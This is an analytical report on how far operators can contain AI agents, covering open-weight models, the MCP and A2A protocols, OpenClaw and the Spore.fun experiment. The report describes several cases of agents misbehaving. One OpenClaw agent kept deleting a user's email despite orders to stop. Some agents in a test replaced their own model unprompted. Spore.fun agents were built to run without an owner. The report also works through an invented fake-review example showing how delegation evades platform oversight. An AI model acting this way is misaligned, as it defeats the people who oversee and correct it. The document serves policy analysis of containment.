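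A patient owner may get by with much less. Kimi and Ergo are "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their weights for each token, about 104 billion parameters in Kimi and 55 billion in Ergo. All the weights must still be in memory, but the machine reads only the active ones for each token, which is about 27.5 GB for Ergo. A workstation with enough ordinary memory, reading 400 GB a second, could therefore produce at most about 15 tokens a second (400/27.5). That would be tedious for a person waiting for answers but acceptable for overnight agent work.

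The smaller model is a much weaker agent, though it would have seemed impressive not long ago. Mozilla found that the best model that runs on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best on a single server scored 10 points below. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash is a hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, which would need 17.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Epoch AI's rough estimate of its score is 144.9, with a range of 141 to 151. Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest model in August 2025, scores 144.7. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in April 2025, ten months before Qwen's release. This gap is consistent with an August 2025 finding, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best closed ones within a year.

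An agent at this level could probably search the web, fill in forms, write persuasive messages and make small changes to code. It would often go wrong over a long task, but many kinds of fraud and spam require only short tasks.

Hardware is only part of H. In Mozilla's 2026 survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named computing costs as a difficulty with open models, 24% named maintenance and 23% named complex deployment. These difficulties deter casual users more than they would deter a criminal group with money and a clear purpose.

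### What the lag is worth

The lag figures support the pessimistic view that developers control any ability for only a few months. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks without human help. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release and in April 2026 offered it only to selected defenders. By late September, Fasano and colleagues had reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had similarly strong abilities. Epoch AI then used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before the fixes reached users.

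The delay was still useful. With Mythos Preview, the selected defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, and repairing a flaw during those months has a lasting benefit. But a boundary around a market has to hold continuously. A few months' delay helps only if people use it to build protections, such as checks by the services that agents deal with, that still work once an open model has the same ability.

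So far, new abilities have mostly appeared first in closed models, which gives some hope that operators will always control the most powerful agents. Closed models have led AISI's hacking tests since it began tracking them in 2023. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. It finds that a closed laboratory jumped ahead at the start of each era and other developers then worked out how to copy it, but that open models caught up in half the time in each later era.

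Mozilla also estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That seems unlikely, because Cloutier and colleagues describe closed laboratories repeatedly jumping ahead, and a curve fitted between two jumps will miss the next. Still, it is too strong to say that closed models will always lead. Their lead depends on money, research and the laboratories' decision not to publish weights, and one leading laboratory could end it by releasing the weights of its best model.

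Even a permanent lead for closed models would protect people only from some kinds of harm. It helps when an agent has to beat opponents, such as other trading agents or the defenders of a well-protected network, because they can use better models. Other harms need only a fixed level of ability. An agent that can run a convincing romance scam today will still be able to run one when closed models are much better. Once an open model reaches the necessary level, operators can no longer prevent the activity by refusing to run it. On present figures, this happens two to seven months after the ability first appears in a closed model on sale if the agent's owner can afford a server, and within about a year if the owner has only a gaming card.

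## MCP and A2A: what the protocols carry across a boundary, and what they do not

An agent that runs an open-weight model on its owner's computer still has to reach someone else's computer to book a room or publish an article. Programmers used to write a separate connection for every service an agent needed. MCP and A2A replace many of these connections with shared formats, so an agent on a hobbyist's machine can call a service the same way an agent on a large company's platform does. Neither standard requires the caller to state which model it uses or where it runs.

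### How an agent uses a tool through MCP

MCP links a client, the part of the harness that sends requests, to a server. The server is a program that offers tools, such as a search of company files or a function that issues refunds. It may run on the same machine as the agent or belong to a firm in another country.

Until July 2026, client and server began with a handshake. The client identified itself, the server typically replied with a session ID, and the client included that ID in every later request. The version of 28 July 2026 removed both the handshake and the session. Under the new rules, summarised in the Model Context Protocol (2026) change list, each request is self-contained. It carries the protocol version and the optional features the client supports, and should also include the client's name. A client may first request a description of the server, but it can also start with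 a tool call.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the steps of an ordinary call:

1. The client requests the list of tools. For each one, the server returns a name, a description in plain language and a schema, which sets out what inputs the tool accepts.
2. The harness adds these descriptions to the text it sends the model, and the model picks a tool.
3. The client sends the server the tool's name and the inputs.
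4. The server runs the tool and returns a result or an error. If the model has supplied a date in the past, for example, the error tells it so and it can try again.

A server may also respond to a call by requesting more input, such as the user's confirmation, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached. If a server has to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, it gives the agent a reference number to include in the next call.

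The safety rules are stricter for servers than for clients. Servers must check inputs, control access and limit how often clients can call them. Clients "should" keep a human able to refuse any call, but in technical standards "should" allows exceptions. An owner who runs the harness can leave the human out, and the server cannot detect this.

Authorisation is optional, so a server can serve anyone who calls. Servers that want to restrict access over the internet normally use OAuth, a standard by which a person gives one program limited access to an account held elsewhere. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the sequence:

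1. The client calls without credentials. The server refuses with error 401 and points to an authorisation server, which issues access tokens.
2. The client identifies itself to the authorisation server, preferably by giving the address of a public file that describes it.
3. The client opens a web page on which the user signs in and approves particular permissions.
4. The authorisation server issues a token that works only at the service the client named.
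5. The client attaches the token to every request from then on.

If the token doesn't cover an action, the server should refuse with error 403 and name the missing permission, which the client can then ask the user to grant. Since the server checks every request, it can cut an account off at the next call. The developer of a closed model can also cut off its API customers, but a tool server can cut off agents running on any model, though only from its own tools.

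A token identifies an account and perhaps a client program, but contains no information about the model. Each request also includes a client name, which the client's programmer can set to anything. The public file in step 2 is slightly better evidence, because it shows that whoever controls a particular web domain vouches for the client. Some services have begun to require stronger proof of which software is calling.

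### How one agent hires another through A2A

A2A is for dealing with another agent, possibly one that a stranger built. An agent available for work publishes an "agent card", a short file at a fixed place on its website. Under A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the card lists the agent's name, its skills, the addresses where it takes requests and any credentials it requires. The provider's name is optional. The card has no standard fields for the model, the hosting company or the country, although the standard allows extensions that could add them.

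A client that knows an agent's website can fetch its card directly. Finding an unknown agent is harder. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for programmers (Ghumare, 2026), explains that a client can also get cards from a registry or from settings a developer entered by hand, but there is no standard registry, so each company has to build or buy its own.

The client then sends a message describing the work. The agent can answer a simple question immediately. For anything longer, it creates a task with an ID and reports the task's state as it changes. A task starts as submitted or working, can pause if the agent needs more information or authorisation, and ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The client can check the state periodically, keep a connection open for updates, or give the agent an address to send them to. It can also request cancellation, but the specification does not guarantee that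 the task will stop, because the work may already be finished or at a stage where the agent can't cancel it.

One principle of the A2A specification is "opaque execution": agents cooperate using the skills they advertise and the messages they exchange, without having to share their plans, memory or tools. A firm can therefore sell an agent's work without showing competitors how the agent operates, and can keep its customers' data private. But the client cannot check whether the hired agent's model still has its safeguards, or whether the agent has passed the job to a third agent.

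Card signatures address a narrower danger, that someone might serve a copy of a trusted agent's card with a different address, so that work and data go to an impostor. AG2, which makes software for building agents, points out that a forged card could also drop a login requirement or advertise abilities the real agent lacks. To sign a card, the publisher puts it into a canonical form, with the fields in a fixed order and the spacing removed, so that everyone starts from identical text, and then computes a signature from this text with a private key. The client rebuilds the canonical form and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the card.

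Signing the card is optional. A signature can verify the card's integrity, but Ghumare distinguishes this from the trustworthiness of the organisation that signed it, which the client still has to judge for itself. An agent whose owner has removed the model's refusals can have a valid signed card.

### What moves when agents "move between platforms"

The phrase "agents move between platforms" can describe several quite different events, and operators lose control in only some of them.

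Most often, the agent stays where it is and sends a request to a service elsewhere, which is what MCP is for. The agent's operator can still watch it and stop it.

With A2A, a task moves. The first agent stays in place and a second one, under somebody else's control, does the work. Microsoft (2026) advertises that developers using its agent software can replace a local agent with a remote A2A agent without changing the code that calls it. To a user this may look like an agent changing platforms, but one agent has stopped working and a different one has started. (MCP has an optional extension, also named Tasks, for tool calls that take a long time. It tracks a job on a server and doesn't treat the server as an agent.)

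An agent's memory and skills can also move. MCP and A2A can both transport files, but neither defines how an agent should store what it has learned or how another should load it. The "skills" on an A2A card only describe what an agent can do. Other formats cover part of this gap. Agent Skills, which Anthropic published as an open standard in 2025, packages instructions and scripts for a type of work in a folder that any compatible harness can read. AGENTS.md is a text file of instructions for coding agents. No memory format is as widely used, but many agents keep their memory in text files or a database, which an owner can copy with ordinary tools.

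To move a running agent, its owner has to set up the harness, the memory, the credentials and access to a model on a new machine. MCP and A2A do none of this. Owners usually use a container image, a standard package of software that many hosts can start. They can copy open weights alongside it as large files. If the agent uses a closed model, only the harness moves, and the model's developer keeps its controls.

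| What moves | What carries it | Who controls the agent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A request | MCP | The same operators as before |
| A delegated task | A2A | The same operators for the first agent; others for the agent that does the work |
| Memory and skills | Ordinary files, some in shared formats such as Agent Skills | Whoever runs the agent that loads them |
| The running agent | Container images and, for open models, weight files | The new host and, for a closed model, its developer |

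A full move is easier because the usual kind of access token works for whoever holds it, on any machine, though each MCP token works at only one service. An agent that stops on one computer and resumes on another could therefore keep using the same accounts, and even the same shopping basket, unless the service detects the change of location and blocks access.

Open weights thus let an owner move the whole agent out of its former operators' reach. The protocols make it easier for an agent to get work done on other systems without moving there itself, which is enough for many forbidden purposes.

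### A forbidden task sent outside

In this invented example, a hotel owner has an agent on a commercial platform that runs a closed model and forbids fake customer reviews. An outside agent called Copy Desk runs an open-weight model on a rented server and will write anything. A review site accepts reviews through an MCP server. The messages below leave out routine fields and shorten some names.

The inside agent has already fetched Copy Desk's card, which offers "short texts, written and published". It sends this A2A request:

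```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-1",
    "parts": [{
      "text": "Write 40 reviews of the Seaview Hotel by different invented guests and post them on the review site."
    }]
  },
  "configuration": {"returnImmediately": true}
}
```

Copy Desk could reject the task. It accepts, and returns a task number:

```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-7",
    "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_WORKING"}
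  }
}
```

Copy Desk's model writes the reviews. For each one, its harness makes an MCP call to the review site:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "post_review",
    "arguments": {
      "hotel": "Seaview",
      "stars": 5,
      "text": "Quiet rooms and a lovely breakfast."
    },
    "_meta": {"clientInfo": {"name": "copy-desk", "version": "1.0"}}
  }
}
```

After the last review, Copy Desk changes the state of task 7 to completed and sends the inside agent a list of what it posted. Each party has seen a different part of this:

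| Party | What it can see | What it can refuse or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Inside operators (the platform and the model's developer) | The request, Copy Desk's card, the task's reported states and the final list | They can block the request, ban Copy Desk's address or close the hotel owner's account |
| Outside host (the company that rents out the server) | The customer's payment details, the computing load and the network connections | It can refuse the customer or switch off the server |
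| Tool server (the review site) | Each review, the account that posted it, the network address and the name "copy-desk" | It can reject a review, limit the rate of posting or close the account |

Of the three, only the inside operators can see the incriminating sentence. The closed model wrote it, so it passed through the developer's servers, and the platform's harness sent it. But they can refuse it only if they recognise it as incriminating. The hotel owner could ask for "forty short accounts of a stay, from varied points of view", which might be an innocent request for advertising copy. The owner could also write to Copy Desk personally. Then the inside operators would see nothing, but the owner would lose the convenience of an agent that already knows the hotel and its bookings.

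The hosting company sees little because A2A requires encryption for production use. The company controls the machine and could in principle examine its memory, but hosts rarely do this without a complaint or a legal order. If Copy Desk ran on its owner's computer, there would be no hosting company.

The review site doesn't know that a hotel ordered the reviews or that an agent on a respectable platform passed on the order. Forty glowing reviews of one hotel from one account would look suspicious, and the site could refuse them for that reason alone. Copy Desk's owner would probably respond by spreading them over many accounts and several weeks. If the site demanded proof of a booking, Copy Desk could pause the task and ask the inside agent for booking records, which would give the inside operators a second chance to notice.

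Once task 7 is under way, the inside operators can send a cancellation, but Copy Desk can carry on anyway. If Copy Desk has given half the reviews to a third agent, the inside operators have no task number for that half. A2A's task numbers help operators track delegated work, as Tomašev and colleagues call for, but they don't give anyone the power to stop work further down the chain.

Operators could follow a chain if everyone in it forwarded a common trace identifier, and the 2026 version of MCP documents a convention for this. Forwarding is voluntary. If a share p of operators forward the identifier, and they do so independently of one another, a chain of n operators is traceable from end to end with probability

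pⁿ

If p is 80% and the chain has three operators, this is about 51%. The figure would be lower for harmful work, because an operator with something to hide is the most likely to drop the identifier.

### Delegation makes it cheaper to leave

The condition for leaving a boundary, V > M + C + H, assumed that an owner takes the whole agent outside. With A2A, an owner can keep the agent inside for ordinary business and send out only the forbidden job. That pays when

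V > m + c + f + pB

V is still the value of what the boundary forbids. The quality loss m now applies to one job, and c covers only the counterparties that job needs. The fee f replaces the hosting cost. The last term is new. Here p is the chance that the inside operators notice, and B is what the owner would lose if they closed the account.

An earlier example had an owner who stayed inside because leaving would cost $5,500 a month and the forbidden activity was worth $5,000. Suppose delegation costs that owner $300 in quality, $1,000 in lost counterparties and $700 in fees, and that losing the account would cost $20,000. If the operators notice 5% of the time, the total is $3,000 and the owner delegates. If they notice 20% of the time, it rises to $6,000 and the owner doesn't. (These figures are as invented as the earlier ones.)

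So the inside operators have some influence over outside work, even though they can't control the outside agent, because they can read what their own agents send out and make an account worth keeping. This influence is much weaker against an owner who can open a new account under another name the next day, since B is then close to zero.

### Who can change the standards

Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes its aim as connecting models to outside systems so that users no longer had to carry out the model's suggestions by hand. Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software, in June. IBM merged a rival protocol into A2A that August, and version 1.0 of A2A followed in March 2026. In August 2026 A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that also hosts MCP.

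MCP has far more evidence of use. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main programming kits when it released the July version. Like the download counts for open-weight models, this figure probably includes many automated repeats, and it doesn't show how many agents make calls. Better evidence may be a statement in the same announcement from Honeycomb, a software-monitoring company, that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service each month.

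Ghumare reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A, but support is a loose term. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, documentation for a tool that checks websites, describes cards as standard inside the agent platforms of large companies and still rare on the open web. As of July 2026, Lumar could not name one public website that had verifiably published a card. The hotel example therefore shows what the protocol allows, but not that agents already hire strangers this way on any scale. An owner who wants outside help can still get it through an ordinary API or a chat message.

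A change to MCP starts as a written proposal, which needs a sponsor among the maintainers. Model Context Protocol (2025) formalized the governance structure and working groups in November 2025, and a newer policy keeps most outdated features available for at least twelve months before removal. A2A's maintainers debate changes at technical steering meetings, and the foundation publishes records of the meetings.

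The foundation could require every agent card to name its model and host, but it couldn't enforce the rule, because agents' messages don't pass through its computers and anyone can keep using the older code. The programmers who maintain A2A's kits have worked to keep older versions usable, since companies would otherwise be slow to upgrade. A dishonest owner could also enter a false answer. The foundation isn't an operator by the definition used so far, because it can't refuse, watch or stop any agent. It does have some influence over defaults. Many developers will keep a programming kit's default settings, so a kit that rejected unsigned cards by default would probably have more effect than a rule in the specification.

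### Open networks and walled gardens

Most consumer agents so far have worked alone. A shop's assistant serves its customers, while a general-purpose assistant clicks through websites built for people. Some researchers expect customers' agents to deal directly with businesses' agents instead. These agents could form an open network, like the web, or several walled gardens, where they deal only with agents the owner has approved.

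A company with hundreds of millions of users is well placed to build a walled garden. It can give its assistant away and charge businesses for access, much as app stores do. It can also offer services customers want, such as screening out frauds, ranking sellers and paying compensation when an agent makes a mistake. Meta took a step in this direction in March 2025, when it gave businesses on Facebook and Instagram free service agents that only users of its own platforms could reach. An open network requires competing firms to agree on how agents find and trust one another, and no single firm would get the full benefit of that work.

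The case for openness starts with why marketplaces can charge fees. Amazon and Expedia can do so partly because it takes buyers and sellers a lot of work to find and understand one another. An agent that can question a thousand sellers in a few minutes removes much of this work. It can also switch easily to a marketplace with an unfamiliar website, so an expensive marketplace would lose customers quickly. Marketplaces would still be useful for settling disputes and vouching for sellers, but they'd have to compete harder on price.

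The history of the web supports both sides. In the 1990s the open web displaced portals that tried to keep users inside, but within about fifteen years a handful of platforms dominated commerce on the web, even though its protocols remained open. MCP and A2A are therefore weak evidence that agent networks will be open, because a company can use A2A for every message on its own platform and still refuse every agent card from outside. Lumar observed that agent cards are common within company platforms and scarce elsewhere, which suggests that this is roughly the situation now.

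Whoever controls discovery could close a network even if every agent used the same protocol. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, describes Agentic Resource Discovery, a standard that authors from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face launched in the summer of 2026. Branscombe observes that controlling how agents find services can influence which services are easy to find, or whether agents can find them at all. A dominant directory might be a useful chokepoint, because whoever runs it could refuse to list agents whose operators won't identify themselves. Being unlisted would hurt a legitimate translation agent that relies on new customers, but a fraud ring could still share its agents' addresses privately.

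Walled gardens would help containment in one respect, since each would have an owner with money at stake and the means to police it. But Tomašev and colleagues' worry about competition remains, and a garden's owner will want to keep out rivals more than it wants to keep out dangerous agents. The two groups may not overlap much. Amazon's lawsuit over Perplexity's shopping agent, for instance, concerns an identifiable company whose agent was buying things for willing customers. Several gardens with different rules would also let an agent's owner choose among several sets of operators, and self-hosted agents could still trade with one another outside the gardens.

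### One common place to check and log

Defenders of shared protocols can reply that these protocols also make agents easier to supervise. When every connection was different, each had its own record format or no records at all. An agent that clicks through a website leaves traces much like a person's, whereas an MCP call has a named tool and labelled inputs, and an A2A task has an ID and a state. A company can send all this traffic through a gateway, a program that inspects outgoing messages, and apply one set of rules.

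The 2026 version of MCP makes this easier. Requests sent over the web must now carry the tool's name in a header, a label outside the body of the message, so a gateway can block or count calls without reading their contents. A server can also have selected inputs copied into headers, so a bank's server could expose the currency of each payment. Microsoft already sells a single MCP endpoint that combines a company's tools and centralizes control of identity and monitoring. MCP's index also lists a working group on interceptors, which examine or alter messages in transit.

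This is a good argument for agents inside the platform. A platform that forced its agents to send every outside request through a gateway would have caught the hotel's message in a form that a second model could read and judge. It would also have to block other routes to the internet, because an agent with a web browser or a command line can get online without using MCP or A2A. Blocking those routes makes the agent less useful, so a strict platform again risks losing customers.

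A tool's name also need not describe what the tool does. The outside agent in the example could have offered its service as an MCP tool named "improve_text", and a gateway that checked only headers would have let it through. Checking the full contents catches more, but it costs the operator more and requires it to read its customers' business correspondence.

A self-hosted agent doesn't have to pass through a gateway on its own side, but it does have to pass through the one at the service it calls. The standard format helps the service control that agent as much as any other. The review site can apply the same limits to Copy Desk as to an agent from a large platform, without knowing what model either one runs. The site still has trouble telling forty invented guests from forty real ones, and no field in either protocol would settle that.

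## OpenClaw: agents run by their users, with interchangeable models

Copy Desk was fictional, but many people already run agents on machines they control. OpenClaw, the best-known software for this, is a free, open-source harness that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025. By 2 March 2026 it had 247,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity, on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). Owners can replace the model and keep the rest of the agent, which makes OpenClaw a useful case for judging how much power a model's developer has.

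### How OpenClaw works

OpenClaw's central part is a gateway, a program that runs continuously on the owner's computer or on a rented server. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes how the gateway connects a language model to messaging apps, email, a calendar, a web browser and the owner's files. The owner writes to the agent through an app such as WhatsApp, and the gateway runs the usual harness loop. The main agent can start subagents, and a repeating "heartbeat" lets it act when nobody has sent a message.

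The agent's memory consists of ordinary text files. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes daily notes and a file called MEMORY.md for lasting facts, preferences and decisions. When a conversation is about to outgrow what the model can read at once, OpenClaw prompts the agent to write down what it should keep. Any language model can read these files, so a new model can use the old one's notes.

The notes may not be much use yet. *Agents of Chaos* found that memory carried over fairly unreliably between sessions. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tested OpenClaw on a long series of tasks, some of them repeated. An hourly routine was supposed to move important memories into MEMORY.md, but it never moved one. On 333 occasions the agent met a task it had already solved, and it never retrieved its earlier answer. The testers had left memory search off in some runs, but the routine also moved nothing in shorter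 runs with search on.

Owners add abilities by downloading skills (the folders of instructions and scripts described earlier), mostly from a public repository called ClawHub. They choose the model in the settings. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) describes a software layer that lets the same agent use models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Owners can change the model with one command, and the agent keeps its files, skills and accounts.

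### What the owner takes over

No company runs the agent, so its owner has to do the work a platform's staff would otherwise do, such as installing updates, protecting passwords, deciding which actions need approval and noticing when something goes wrong. Claw Times, retelling a VentureBeat story, reports that OpenClaw has no central kill switch and no way to update every installation at once. Its maintainers can publish a fix, but each owner has to install it.

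Owners may also find their own agents hard to stop. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, had told an OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting Yue's email anyway and continued despite messages ordering it to stop. Yue could not stop it by phone and had to run to the computer.

OpenClaw still depends on outside firms. It needs an internet connection and accounts with messaging and email services, and many owners also rely on a model provider or a hosting company. At least 30% of the installations that Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found online in January 2026 appeared to be on Alibaba's cloud. Any of these firms could refuse to serve an owner, though to most of them the owner's account looks much like any other customer's. Employers can forbid OpenClaw on computers they own, as Chinese authorities did for state agencies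 in March 2026.

### Exposed installations

Nobody knows how many people use OpenClaw. Security firms count installations whose control page is visible from the public internet, and their figures vary widely. Censys found 21,639 on 31 January 2026. SecurityScorecard found 40,214 in February, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. The firm's count later peaked at 135,000. In late March, an executive at Cato Networks reported almost 500,000 from a live search of Censys data.

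That last figure is probably much too high. An analysis on longform.social gives a Censys count of 63,070 for 31 March, based on closer checks of what each machine was running. By July the number was just over 54,000, according to ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI* (2026), an automated summary of an Axios story. All these counts leave out people who run OpenClaw privately at home, so the number of users could be far larger.

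Most of the visible control pages that Censys found in January still required a password-like token. But SecurityScorecard judged 63% of the installations in its February count vulnerable to attack, and linked 549 of them to earlier breaches. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester quoted by Krebs on Security, warned that a badly configured page could let a stranger read the agent's stored passwords and months of private messages, and change what the owner sees. Anyone with that much access would become an operator of the agent without the owner's knowledge.

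### Tampered skills and unclear owners

On 1 February 2026, the security company Koi Security disclosed an organised campaign to spread malicious skills through ClawHub. By 5 February, investigators had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, one of which had published 677 of them. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains that the skills stole passwords, cryptocurrency and the keys that give access to paid AI models. Publishing a skill required only a file of instructions and an account more than a week old. ClawHub did not tie accounts to verified identities, so nothing distinguished the twelve accounts from those of honest newcomers beforehand.

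Estimates of how many skills are malicious differ. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco figure of more than 800, about 20% of ClawHub at the time. It also cites a survey of 98,380 skills from several public registries, which confirmed only 157 as malicious, or 0.16%. The survey covered more registries, and it probably missed some malicious skills because it counted only confirmed cases. ClawHub's managers can remove a malicious skill from ClawHub, but copies remain on users' machines.

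There is less evidence about agents whose owners nobody could identify. An internet scan gives a machine's address and often its host, but not the name of the person who set up the agent. In the clearest case of confused ownership, an attacker tampered with Cline, a coding assistant. Krebs on Security reports that thousands of systems then received OpenClaw, with full access, without their owners' consent. Those owners might not have known the agent was there. Moltbook, a social network for agents, registered more than 1.5 million of them in under a week, and a registration alone doesn't reveal who is behind an agent. Investigators with a court order might still be able to find an owner.

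### Anthropic changes its terms

The closest thing to a test of a developer's power over OpenClaw came in April 2026. Many users had been running their agents on Claude through flat-rate monthly subscriptions. On 4 April Anthropic stopped them from using those subscriptions for OpenClaw and said it would extend the restriction to other outside harnesses. It did not ban OpenClaw, and Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) explains that users could still use every Claude model by paying for what they used.

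Anthropic said the reason was capacity. It had priced subscriptions for people typing questions, while an agent can run all day. Running one continuously for a day costs $1,000 to $5,000 at the usual metered prices, according to The Next Web, though this must describe extreme cases. Some users said their bills would rise by a factor of 10 to 50. Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, accused Anthropic of locking out open source.

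Anthropic soon loosened the restriction. By late April, OpenClaw's documentation, quoted by the Taiwanese technology site KOCPC, stated that Anthropic staff had again allowed subscribers to connect OpenClaw through Claude's own command-line program. In May Anthropic announced separate credits for outside agents. The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* reports that it paused that plan in June, just before the start date. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* confirms that third-party use still counts against ordinary subscription limits. The April rule may still have applied to some other harnesses, since a blogger who logged in to Claude directly through one called Pi in July was billed for each token.

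Anthropic had changed the terms for a harness it didn't run, within days and without needing anyone's agreement. OpenClaw's documentation page *Anthropic* warns users that this could happen again without any change to OpenClaw itself. But Anthropic backed away while competing with OpenAI on price, which fits the earlier worry that a strict company loses business to its rivals.

### What users switched to, and what it cost

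Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* gives the best account of a switch, made by one analyst. After the April change, the analyst faced metered Claude charges of $25 to $50 a day for a personal assistant that did coding, reviewed documents and organised files. The analyst considered running a model at home, but had graphics cards with only 24 GB of memory and found a five-month wait for a suitable Mac. Instead, the analyst used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, to switch the same agent to Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, which cut costs roughly twentyfold.

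Published prices make that saving believable. If an agent reads k tokens for every token it writes, the ratio between the costs of two models is

R = (k × p + q) / (k × p′ + q′)

Here p and q are the first model's prices per million tokens read and written, and p′ and q′ are the second's. Dataconomy lists Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 and $25, and the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 at $0.30 and $1.10. If we assume k is 10, R is 75/4.1, or about 18. With GLM-5 as the second model, at $0.30 and $2.55, R is about 14.

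The condition for leaving is V > M + C + H. The analyst had no forbidden purpose, so V was about zero. The counterparties had no reason to treat the agent differently, so C was also about zero. But H, the change in running costs, was strongly negative. Cutting a bill of $25 to $50 a day twentyfold saves about $700 to $1,400 a month, so staying with Claude would have made sense only if its better work were worth more than that. Many people can therefore leave a strict developer for reasons unrelated to its rules.

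The loss of quality is harder to estimate. The analyst thought that a light personal assistant did not need Anthropic's larger models, but kept a Claude subscription for serious coding. *OpenClaw and Ollama in Agentic AI* (2026) tested an open-weight model with only 4 billion parameters, small enough for an ordinary laptop. The model completed 7 of 15 tasks alone and 14 with OpenClaw's tools and lasting memory. Some tasks required tools or memory, so it was bound to do badly without them. The paper shows that a small model can do simple agent work, but doesn't compare it with Claude.

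One analyst's experience is weak evidence of what thousands of users did, and Anthropic only raised a price. An outright refusal would be a harder test, though users could respond with the same single command. A person may not need to give that command. Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reports that the testing company Irregular found agents in a test environment replacing their own underlying model without being told to.

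### Who controls an OpenClaw agent

After the analyst's switch, OpenRouter and the company running Kimi still handled each of the agent's requests and could have refused them. The comparison therefore needs a separate column for open-weight models run on someone else's servers.

| | Closed model, such as Claude | Open-weight model on a company's servers | Open-weight model on the owner's computer |
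|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse to run it? | The developer can refuse its model, and the owner can then choose another | The company serving the model can refuse, but others may offer the same one | Only the owner |
| Who can see what it does? | The owner; the developer sees what the gateway sends to the model | The owner; the company serving the model sees what the gateway sends | Only the owner |
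| Who can stop it? | The owner; the developer can interrupt it until the owner changes model | The owner; the company can interrupt it until the owner changes supplier | Only the owner |
| Who can refuse to deal with it? | Messaging services, websites and other counterparties | The same counterparties | The same counterparties |

As in the earlier comparison, using a rented server adds the hosting company to the first three rows, and anyone who deals with the agent can see their own dealings with it.

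If a developer cuts off access to a closed model, the agent's gateway, memory and skills stay intact on the owner's machine, so the interruption could last only a few minutes. An owner whose agent is run by a platform may have to rebuild it elsewhere if the platform closes the account.

Few owners will have a powerful model at home. OpenClaw's *Local models* suggests equipment costing about $30,000 or more for comfortable use. OpenClaw can now install a smaller local model for its users, with a warning that such models lack hosted services' safety filters. The middle column is therefore the realistic choice for most people who leave a closed model, and it still includes companies that a regulator could approach.

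### Whether most users keep a closed model

Defenders of operator-based containment can object that most people never change the default settings. An owner who sets up OpenClaw with an Anthropic account gets Claude Opus 5.5 by default. Claude was also so popular among OpenClaw users that Anthropic complained about the strain. If most owners stay with Claude or GPT, a few developers can still watch most agents.

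Owners may have less reason to leave Anthropic over price than they did in April. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, now costs $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written, for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. That is less than the price Dataconomy reported for MiniMax M2.5, so an owner who only wants a cheap assistant may be able to stay with Anthropic.

The available usage data have large gaps but suggest the opposite. In early December 2026, OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* page showed that OpenClaw agents had called 504 models through the service. The ten most used that month processed about 8.5 trillion tokens. StepFun's Step 5 Preview was first, with 3.03 trillion, and models from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Z.ai and Nvidia took the next eight places. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna came tenth, with 1.5% of the top ten's tokens, and no Anthropic or Google model made the list.

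These figures cover only traffic through OpenRouter, which attracts people who want to choose among models. They leave out owners who pay Anthropic or OpenAI directly and those who run a model at home. They also count tokens, so a few heavy users of a cheap model can outweigh many light users of Claude. No earlier snapshot shows whether the April change led people to switch models.

Most OpenClaw owners may therefore still use a closed American model. But according to the OpenRouter figures, agents already do a great deal of work without one. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all refused OpenClaw, its users could switch to models that other OpenClaw agents already use heavily.

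## Spore.fun and self-funding agents: running with no owner in charge

Every OpenClaw agent has an owner who pays its bills and can in principle switch it off. Spore.fun, an experiment that began on 25 December 2024, was meant to run agents without owners. Its agents held their own money, paid for their own computing and produced successors, and people were not supposed to direct an agent once it had started. An agent that actually ran this way would not even have an owner who could switch it off.

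### How the agents worked

Marvin Tong and a team from Phala Network, which rents out computing in exchange for cryptocurrency, built Spore.fun. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, describe an agent's life cycle:

1. A new agent, made from a language model and an open-source harness called ElizaOS, issues a token on the Solana blockchain and opens an account on X.
2. It posts jokes, price news and replies to persuade people to buy the token.
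3. It pays the rent for its computing from a wallet that it controls.
4. If the token's total value reaches $500,000, the agent copies its settings, with random changes to such things as how often it posts, and starts one or more offspring. If the token falls short within a set time, such as 14 days, the agent deletes itself and its remaining money goes to a common treasury.

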